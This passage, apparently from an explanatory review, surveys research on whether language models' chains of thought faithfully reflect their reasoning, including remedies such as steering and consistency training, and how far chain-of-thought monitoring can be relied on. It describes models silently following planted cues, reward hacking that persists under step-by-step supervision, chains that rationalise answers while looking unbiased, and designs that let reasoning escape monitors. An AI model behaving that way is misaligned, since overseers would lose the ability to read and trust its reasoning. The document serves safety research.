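Answering the parts separately improved faithfulness. The final answer depended more on the written steps, and the effect of the suggestion fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell by about four points, possibly because an answer that depends more on its steps is more exposed to mistakes in them. The suggestion still had some influence, perhaps because the model sees the original question when it plans the subquestions and again when it combines the answers.

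Splitting the question cannot hide stored knowledge, which is not part of the prompt, but it can break some associations. A model asked only for the square root of 119 gets no cue for the 5-12-13 triangle. If a model is asked for the distributor of *UHF* in one conversation and for that company's founder in another, it cannot go directly from the film to the founder.

Splitting a question into subquestions could make the model more likely to answer from memory when a passage contradicts what it remembers. If one subquestion is when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the model answers it without the passage, it will say 1889. Each subquestion must therefore include the relevant text, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that their model sometimes left out necessary context.

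### Why voting keeps a shared bias

Self-consistency helps when the chains in the vote make different mistakes. Suppose that, for the earlier right triangle with a leg of 5 cm and a hypotenuse of 12 cm, each chain independently has a 60% chance of reaching the correct perimeter of 27.9 cm and otherwise answers 30 cm. A vote among 5 chains is then right 68% of the time, and a vote among 21 chains is right 83% of the time.

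If the familiar triple leads 60% of the chains to answer 30 cm, then by the same arithmetic the vote is wrong 68% of the time with 5 chains and 83% of the time with 21. Voting selects the answer the model gives most often, so it turns a moderate bias towards a wrong answer into a nearly consistent error. Strong agreement among chains is therefore poor evidence that stored knowledge has not biased them.

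Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked how voting affects faithfulness. A vote should filter out unfaithful chains if they tend to disagree with one another, but they should agree and win if they reflect the model's confident prior belief. Mehta gave four models 100 GSM8K word problems and sampled 1, 5 or 20 chains for each. A chain counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning.

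With five chains, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.51. Gemini 3 Flash became more accurate (81% to 86%) but slightly less faithful (0.26 to 0.21). DeepSeek-V3.2, already 98% accurate, became more faithful (0.44 to 0.54). Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, but its faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89.

The result for Claude looks like a measurement problem, although Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. The model writes every chain from the same prompt with the same settings, so the average score per chain should stay about the same however many it writes. Accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on exactly 100 problems, which suggests that some were missing. Distinguishing a real effect from a measurement problem would require scoring the chains that reached the winning answer separately from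 the rest, preferably on questions where models have strong prior beliefs. Voting can improve the answer, but it doesn't make any individual chain more valid or more faithful.

### Handing the problem to a theorem prover

In a syllogism, only the logical form should matter, so another remedy is to take the judgement away from the language model. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* describes a system that does this with the small model Qwen3 4B. The model translates each sentence into first-order logic, so that "All roses are flowers" becomes

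∀x (rose(x) → flower(x))

which means that anything that is a rose is also a flower. A simple program then rewrites the formulas in the format of Prover9, an automated theorem prover, and Prover9 determines whether the conclusion follows.

| Judge | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, from the sentences | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, from the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Prover9, from the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 |

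Translation alone did not help, since the model judged the formulas even less accurately than the sentences. The content effect was also larger, probably because the formulas still contain names such as "computer", which can indicate whether the conclusion is plausible, whereas Prover9 treats these names as arbitrary symbols.

The competition's content effect differs from the one Bertolazzi and colleagues used. It averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid ones. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore score 50 without any belief bias. Chance also raises the score. For an unbiased system with accuracy *a*, tested on *N* arguments of each of the four kinds, the paper derives

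expected content effect ≈ 200 × √[a(1 − a) / (πN)]

The official test had about 48 arguments of each kind. At the system's test accuracy of 95.3%, the formula gives about 3.5. The system scored 3.2, so it showed no sign of bias beyond chance.

The bias can still enter during translation, because a model that sees the whole argument might translate an ambiguous premise in whichever way makes a plausible conclusion follow. To reduce this risk, the system translates one sentence at a time. Translating the whole argument at once gave 95.8% accuracy and a content effect of 2.1, so the precaution made no measurable difference on these short sentences.

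The clear translation errors were of another kind. In one, the model translated "not composed of computers" as "noncomputer", a new term that Prover9 could not connect to "computer" in the premises. When the model had to write directly in Prover9's format, 18% of its formulas contained syntax errors and the content effect rose to 12.2. That rise may have little to do with belief, since broken formulas mostly affect valid arguments, which are judged valid only if Prover9 finds a proof.

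Stored knowledge is more likely to affect the translation of a longer text. If a model wrote 1889 as the opening date when translating the altered Eiffel passage, the prover would derive a wrong interval by valid steps. The method makes the reasoning valid from the formulas onwards, and the explanation is faithful from there because the formulas and the proof produce the verdict. Neither guarantee covers the translation, and many everyday questions have no good translation into logic.

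### Steering the activations

Steering had already cut one model's content effect in Bertolazzi and colleagues' experiments. In its simplest form, it adds a fixed direction *v* to the activations at one layer:

new activation = old activation + α × v

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested steering as a remedy on more models. They ran each model on 2,400 training syllogisms and calculated *v* as the average activation before correct verdicts minus the average before wrong ones. They then tried values of α from −3 to 3. The table shows five of the eight models, with the content effect defined much as it was in the competition.

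| Model | Accuracy | Content effect | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% (no gain) | 17.5 (no gain) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |

For two of these models, steering worked best with a negative α, even though *v* points from wrong verdicts to correct ones. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments. The direction therefore seems mostly to move the model towards answering "valid" or "invalid". This measure counts a general preference for either verdict as bias, so some of the fall in the content effect may come from correcting that preference.

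For models that a fixed push did not help, the researchers used K-CAST, which chooses the direction of the push separately for each argument. It finds the training arguments whose activations are most similar to those of the new argument. If most of them are valid, it pushes towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0. On Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy did not change and the content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

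In effect, K-CAST uses a separate classifier to decide whether the argument is valid and then steers the model toward that verdict. The gain on Llama shows that the model's activations contain information about validity that its unsteered answers do not reflect, but not that steering makes the model reason better.

Steering also transferred unevenly to other reasoning tests. On ProntoQA's artificial logic problems, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 53.6% to 56.4% but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

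### Steering towards an abstract version

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used a different target for each argument. They paired each syllogism with a version that replaces its content words with letters, so "All flowers need water" becomes "All X need Y". They then trained small networks, called Abstractors, to predict the activation for an abstract syllogism from the activation for an ordinary one of the same validity. Training also pushed the prediction away from the activations for abstract syllogisms of the opposite validity.

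At test time the model processes the argument twice. On the first pass, the Abstractors read the activation at the last token and predict the abstract one, â. On the second pass, the method mixes â into the activations *a* of the argument's tokens, more strongly towards the end:

new activation = (1 − α) × a + α × â

The study's main score, bias-penalised accuracy, is overall accuracy multiplied by (1 − gap). The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model with 95% accuracy on the first kind and 65% on the second has an overall accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. The table gives the scores for English. Its first column averages over all the data, and the last three columns cover the same third of it.

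| Model | Unmodified | Chain of thought | Fine-tuning | Abstractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 81.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8% | 69.9% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 34.3% | 88.1% | 94.8% |

A chain of thought improved all three scores but left a large bias, and it barely helped Mistral. In one failure, the premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds. The proposed conclusion was that no birds are cows, which is true but does not follow. In its chain of thought, the model classified the argument as valid on the grounds that a bird is not a mammal. The model supplied that fact from memory, and the argument would be valid only if it were added as a premise.

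This looks worse for chain-of-thought reasoning than the results from Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought removed most of the content effect in most of their models. Maraia and colleagues asked the models to reason within a few sentences, which may have left too little room to work through the argument's form.

The Abstractors probably do more than strip away content. If they did only that, a steered model should at best match its own accuracy on the abstract syllogisms. In English, all six steered models in the study exceeded that accuracy, by 4% to 17%. This may be because the Abstractors learned separate targets for valid and invalid arguments and so had to learn to tell them apart, much like the classifier in K-CAST.

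Steering lowered scores on a multilingual exam test, more on factual subjects such as geography than on formal reasoning. Suppressing content is a mistake when the question is about that content, so someone has to decide when to turn the steering on.

Both studies mainly show better verdicts, and neither tested whether steering makes the written chain more valid or faithful. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. found that steered models often invented reasons for the answers imposed on them, so a corrected verdict could come with a chain that merely rationalises it.

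### Training a model to ignore a cue

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect lasts without further intervention at test time. Chua, Rees and colleagues tested this approach in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions without any cue and recorded its chains and answers. They then added a user's suggestion pointing to a randomly chosen option and trained the model to respond with the text it had written before. This method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. As a control, they trained another copy of the model on its own responses to prompts without cues.

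The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a wrong option when something in the prompt favoured it. Two rows instead show the share of answers that changed after the question "Are you sure?" or after the researchers swapped the order of the options.

| Influence | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suggestion (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
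| A wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| A black square beside the option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact about the option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| The lucky or unlucky outcome of a bet | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| An argument for the wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Training on one influence reduced the other eight by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. The reduction was smallest for the order of the options, perhaps because the prompt contains no cue the model could learn to ignore. The training did not make answers more consistent across different wordings of the same question.

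Knowledge bias resembles these weak cases. Chua and colleagues point out that their method needs a prompt without the bias, and no prompt is free of what a model has stored. Of the nine biases, the inserted answer is the closest to a prior belief, and it kept three-quarters of its effect. A question with invented names might serve as the unbiased prompt, much as Maraia and colleagues used letters, but Chua and colleagues did not try this.

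*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this training with a version that works on activations, using multiple-choice tests where the user suggests a wrong answer. For a prompt with a cue, the second version trains the model to produce activations close to those it originally produced without the cue. It covers only the tokens at the end that the prompts with and without the cue share.

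In an initial test without training, copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B raised the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Training on activations instead raised it to 64%. Across five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off, the two kinds of training reduced the effect of suggestions about equally.

Both methods improve the answer only if the model answers well without the cue. Otherwise they teach it to be consistently wrong. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt.

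### Training a model to disclose influences

Another approach leaves the influence in place and trains the model to report it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, models learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning with a hint in each prompt, and 75% of the hints were correct. As training progressed, the models followed wrong hints much more often but still seldom mentioned the hints.

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to prevent this by adding a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. There, the model learns from chains that disclose when a cue, such as a professor's opinion, affected the answer. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning in which other cues signalled which wrong answers would earn a reward. According to Siegel (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, disclosure rose from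 11% to 94%. The method does not aim to stop the model from following the cue, so a model can become much more faithful and still give just as many wrong answers.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain if it helps a second model, the simulator, to predict how the first model would answer an altered question. When the prompt contains a cue, the altered question is the same one without it. The training has four main steps:

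1. The model answers both versions of the question.
2. The simulator reads the chain and answer for the version with the cue and predicts the other answer.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain, for example to admit the cue's influence, until the simulator succeeds or ten attempts have failed.
4. Training makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

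The score combines two rates. Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly treats as unaffected:

score = √(recall × specificity)

A recall of 50% and a specificity of 98% give a score of 70%. A model that always attributed its answer to the cue, whether or not the cue affected it, would have a specificity near zero and therefore a low score.

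On four question sets, the training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning her opinion. Afterwards, it wrote in its chain of thought that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes if she hadn't given her opinion, then openly deferred to her view.

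The training transferred to cues it had not included, but only if they supported an option. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on these cues, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that marked an option as wrong.

Hase and Potts also trained models on more general alterations, such as asking for the least instead of the most, or asking about a different substance. These are closer to knowledge bias, because a chain that gives the real reasons for an answer should help predict the answers to related questions. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the gain came from more predictable answers, not better chains. There was no gain on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. Training on cues did not improve performance on these alterations either.

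*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that success with planted cues will carry over to biases that arise without them. It looked for such biases, including reactions to demographic details, in the reasoning model QwQ-32B and an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both very rarely mentioned the biases the study detected, although Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models mentioned planted cues much more often than ordinary models did. The paper suggests that a model can recognise and describe an explicit cue more easily than a learned bias.

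### Chains that look unbiased

All of this training rewards certain kinds of text, so a model might learn to write chains that look unbiased while the bias still determines some of its answers. Consistency training guards against this for the cue it uses, because the target text includes the answer as well as the steps. Its effect on other influences is less certain. Chua and colleagues found that training reduced the share of GPT-3.5's chains on MMLU that were biased but coherent from 27.2% to 15.1%. The steps in these chains supported the wrong answer and gave a reader no obvious reason to doubt them. Among the answers that followed a user's suggestion, the share that mentioned it fell from 4% to zero after training.

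Checking each step during training may not prevent this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models can keep exploiting a reward under step-by-step supervision while their steps look logical.

The disclosure rate can fall to zero whether training reduces or increases the number of silently biased answers. Suppose that before training, a cue changes 30 answers out of 100, and the chain mentions its influence in 10 of those cases. If the cue changes only 10 answers after training and no chain mentions it, the disclosure rate falls from 33% to zero, and the number of silently biased answers falls from 20 to 10. If the cue still changes 30 answers and no chain mentions it, the disclosure rate is also zero, but the number of silently biased answers rises to 30. Dhoot and colleagues' measure, the excess rate of silently following a cue, distinguishes these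 cases, but researchers also need to apply it to influences that the training did not include. For stored knowledge, they can compare real names with invented ones, as MemoReason does, or familiar syllogisms with nonsense ones.

Zaman and Srivastava measure a direct effect by adding the cue to the prompt but keeping the chain written without it, which shows whether the cue influences the answer without going through the written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* similarly changes the hint in either the prompt or the chain and measures which change affects the answer more. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, the effect of the hint in the prompt grew relative to that of the hint in the chain. The paper reports that several changes to the training method made the chains more faithful.

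Activations can help too, but they need careful interpretation. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on outputs alone, its answers with and without the cue became more alike, but its activations moved further apart. The cue may still have a hidden influence, or the model may have learned to recognise the cue so that it can ignore it, which requires some internal trace of the cue. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a probe to read the cued answer from the activations before the chain of thought begins, then remove that signal and see whether the final answer changes.

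## What a chain of thought can be used as evidence for

None of these remedies makes every chain of thought faithful, so people need to know what they can learn from an imperfect one. Barez and colleagues argue that chains are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reaches its answers. Other researchers think chains are highly informative on tasks that a model can't do without writing out steps. The two sides mostly have different uses in mind, so they disagree less than it seems.

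### How much research relies on chains

To find out how many papers depend on chains of thought being faithful, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought in their abstracts and had at least eight pages. They used GPT-4o to assign each paper to one of five levels based on excerpts. Their instructions to the model included the question of which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains do not reflect the model's computation.

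| What the paper does with chains | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Makes no claim that they explain the model, or only a passing one | 63.1% |
| Presents them to people as explanations, but no method or argument depends on this | 15.2% |
| Uses a method that depends on their being faithful | 18.6% |
| Makes a claim about safety or deployment that depends on their being faithful | 3.1% |

The last two rows add up to 21.7%. Their combined share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous robots (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). It did not fall over the period.

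The overall figure is probably too high. An annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and disagreed with 10 of its placements in the top two levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o had put about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so the annotator rejected nearly half of them. Most of the 10 papers used chains inside a method, for example as a training signal, but never claimed that the chains explained the model. The true share could be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers.

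The results also depend on how the papers are classified. The July 2025 version of the study, *CoT Is Not Explainability*, reported 24.4% overall and 63% for autonomous systems (17 of 27 papers). Interpretability specialists seem to rely on chains less. In a separate set of 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability, Barez and colleagues found that 20 used a chain as the explanation itself and 165 did not use chains at all.

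### Objections to requiring faithfulness

Barez and colleagues think people can keep using chains of thought, but they recommend that anyone who presents one as an explanation test whether it is faithful and report the result.

Some researchers argue that an explanation can be useful even if it does not describe what the model did. Suppose a model makes a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from a similar case in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification can still help a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues accept this, but warn that such explanations may lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors. If the copied case came from a very different kind of patient, the textbook justification would not reveal it.

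Barez and colleagues see no clear evidence that chains become more faithful as models improve, though others expect this. They point out that Lanham and colleagues found that chains became less faithful as models got larger. Better tools for reading activations could fill the gaps in a chain, but the current ones often need a lot of computation and do not scale to the largest models.

People often give false reasons for their own choices, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977, so faithfulness may also seem too strict a standard. Barez and colleagues reply that in important matters we can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a chain of thought without checking it. They add that researchers can inspect a model's activations more freely than anyone can inspect another person's thoughts, though what they say about the current tools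 weakens this argument in practice.

The view that Barez and colleagues come closest to accepting is that a model may need its written steps to reach the answer on difficult tasks. They conclude that faithfulness should be judged task by task.

### When a model has to write out its steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues from the design of transformers that a chain of thought is informative even if it leaves a great deal out. One pass through the layers allows only so much sequential work, so a model that solves a hard problem must usually pass some intermediate results through the text. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning models have little control over what they write in their chains of thought, which is a related reason to expect the chains to be informative.

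METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. METR gave each model mathematics problems that it had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple choice, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

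METR wrote 131 clues, some much harder to decode than others. One is an email exchange about a brainteaser in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. The emails give the answer to the mathematics problem as 4 more than the answer to the brainteaser, which is 11, so the answer to the problem is 15. METR had each model try to decode the clues without a chain of thought, and counted a clue as needing one if the model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time.

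In 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown how it decoded the clue nor mentioned it. This standard is much looser than requiring the model to disclose the clue. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims to have dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain passes because it shows the arithmetic, even though it gives a false source for it. Under a stricter standard that required chains to acknowledge the clue, the models did not pass reliably, even when the clues were complex.

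The results also help explain the low disclosure rates in earlier hint tests. METR reused three of Anthropic's clues, including a professor's opinion and an answer in the question's metadata. Every model could get the answer from these clues without a chain of thought, so the models didn't need to write about the clues to use them.

METR also tested whether a reader could tell from the chain that a model had used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain and the response, but not the clue. o3 correctly classified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. It did about as well on clues that models could use without a chain.

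Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. Suppose models use a clue in 100 of 10,000 runs. The detector would catch 99 of those 100, but it would also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flagged run in five would be a real case. The test may also have been too easy, because the runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues used problems it sometimes could. A chain that fails to solve a problem and then gives the right number is obviously suspicious. The models also often ignored the clues, so METR used an unusual prompt to make them use them, and it acknowledges that this may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

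Knowledge bias is more like the simple clues than the brainteaser. A model can recall a familiar fact in one pass, and on questions that mostly test recall, Boppana and colleagues could predict the answer before the chain began. The argument from necessary computation is therefore weakest on the questions that a model is most likely to answer from stored knowledge.

Even where the steps are necessary, they may not show why the model took them. When a model uses 1889 instead of the 1901 given in the altered passage about the Eiffel Tower, a reader can see the wrong date in the calculation, and the answer depends on it. The reader can infer that the date came from memory only because the passage gives a different one. If the remembered date had only led the model to favor one reading of an ambiguous passage, the chain could show every calculation without any sign of that influence.

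### What each use requires

A reader can use a valid chain of thought to *check a derivation*, whether or not the chain is faithful. Anyone can confirm that 25 + 144 = 169 and that the perimeter of the triangle is 30 cm, even if the model remembered the 30 and wrote the steps afterwards. But the reader must be able to judge every step without taking any recalled facts on trust.

*Explaining a decision* to a patient or a court is more demanding. A patient who asks why a system recommended a biopsy may want to know whether the recommendation is medically justified, or what led the system to make it. A doctor can answer the first question by checking the reasons in the chain against medical knowledge, but answering the second requires a faithful chain. Barez and colleagues warn that a medical chain could leave out a misleading correlation the model relied on, and that a plausible legal argument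 could hide a bias the model learned in training.

Changing the details of a case gives better evidence of what caused a decision than reading the chain of thought. If a system refuses a loan application but approves the same application with a different postcode, the postcode mattered, even if the chain discusses only income. One run of each version isn't enough, because models do not always give the same answer twice. A judge or doctor may still check the written reasons and adopt them as their own reasons for accepting the decision, but those reasons may have nothing to do with how the system reached it.

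A chain is a good source of hypotheses for *diagnosing an error*. The chain that gets 48 years for the Eiffel question suggests that 1889 is the error, and an engineer can test this by correcting the date and letting the model continue. If the answer becomes 60, the wrong date was probably the cause. A chain without visible errors is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the chain would look for a fault in detection when the fault was in classification.

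Barez and colleagues also distinguish failures by what a reader can still learn from the chain. When a model corrects an error without acknowledging it, the chain contains a contradiction that a careful reader can find. When the model takes a shortcut that the chain omits, the chain may be incomplete without being false, and it can still be useful once other tests support it. A chain that rationalises an answer is actively misleading because it describes a decision process that did not take place.

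*Predicting the answer to a changed question* requires the chain to give the rule the model used. If a chain states the false rule about the longer leg, and the model uses that rule, a reader can predict the model's wrong answers for other triangles. If the chain gives Pythagoras' theorem but the model remembered the 5-12-13 triangle, the prediction might fail for legs of 7 and 11, which belong to no familiar triple. Hase and Potts found that training models to write more predictive chains helped very little with general changes of this kind. It is usually easy to ask the model the changed question, and its answer is better evidence than a prediction from the chain.

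### Checking the answer without trusting the chain

In some fields, people can verify an answer without relying on the chain of thought. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a model can write a proof in a formal language and a program can check it.

One such language is Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. An accepted proof is valid whether the model found it by a sound plan, a lucky analogy or a long series of failed attempts, even if its chain of thought describes none of this correctly. The check does not show how the model found the proof. People also still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, much as someone has to verify the translation when Prover9 is used to check a syllogism.

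A judgement about a chest scan has no such checker, because no fixed rules determine from the image whether a shadow is cancer. A biopsy may settle the question, but the model's recommendation was supposed to help decide whether to do one. Developers can compare past recommendations with later diagnoses and find, say, that a system is right 95% of the time. This gives a doctor good reason to take the system seriously, but it doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. The chain of thought might help to find an error if it refers to a feature that isn't in the image, but it won't help if the model writes equally plausible reasons for right and wrong diagnoses.

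On factual questions, the value of a chain of thought as evidence depends on whether its facts can be checked. Someone can look up a well-documented date, and Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by keeping only chains whose facts all passed a check against web sources. For an obscure date, there may be no reliable source, or the sources may disagree, as the two Wikipedias do about the area of Mérida. If the premises are unverified memories, even valid and confident reasoning adds little to the model's bare answer.

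### Reasoning that a model does not write down

The argument that chains of thought are informative depends on how much a model can compute before it has to write something. Suppose a problem needs 400 operations in sequence and one pass allows 100. The model needs at least four passes, so intermediate results must go through the text at least three times. If a pass allows 200 operations, they need to go through the text only once. If it allows 400, the model can answer without writing any intermediate results, and any chain it writes may be a rationalisation. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much sequential reasoning a model can do without writing, and recommends that AI companies share information about how much of it their designs allow.

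Developers can increase the capacity by sending the activations through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. This is called recurrent depth, and a model built this way is a looped transformer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token gets the equivalent of 44 layers of computation, but the model stores weights for only 22. Another model, Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 in total. The activations that pass from one loop to the next are lists of numbers that people can't read as text.

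In September 2026, OpenAI's use of recurrent depth in Astra, then its forthcoming model, caused a public dispute. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve the model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on safety experts' concerns about Astra, credits The Information with first reporting the use of recurrent depth. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible.

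*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a more specific answer from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping, but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Astra still writes chains of thought either way. For the argument from necessary computation, total depth matters more than how the model achieves it, because running 32 layers twice allows about as many sequential operations as running 64 layers once.

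If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's design only modestly increases how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten. Several of the experts Kahn cites were worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Developers can also add loops more easily than layers. Huginn, a research model, was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. It isn't clear that so many loops would be worthwhile in a large commercial model, since Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought too little improvement to be worth adding.

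The two sides of the dispute had recently agreed on the underlying problem. According to TNW (2026), researchers from both sides were among the roughly forty people who wrote a July 2025 position paper describing the ability to monitor chains of thought as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

Models may come to need their chains less even if their design doesn't change. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that improved pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, is making models much smarter without any written reasoning. He adds that current models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI avoids training on the content of the reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to make it look good, but it has to supervise many of those messages. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring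 chains is gradually diminishing. Because a task that requires written steps for one model may not require them for a later one, researchers have to test each new model without a chain, as METR did with its clues.

Other designs could make explanations easier to verify. Barez and colleagues describe models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which leaves smaller and more recognisable circuits. Researchers could then compare a written step more directly with the computation behind it. Such a model could still write an unfaithful chain, but researchers could detect it more easily. For now, these models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size, and making them large enough to match that performance is impractical.
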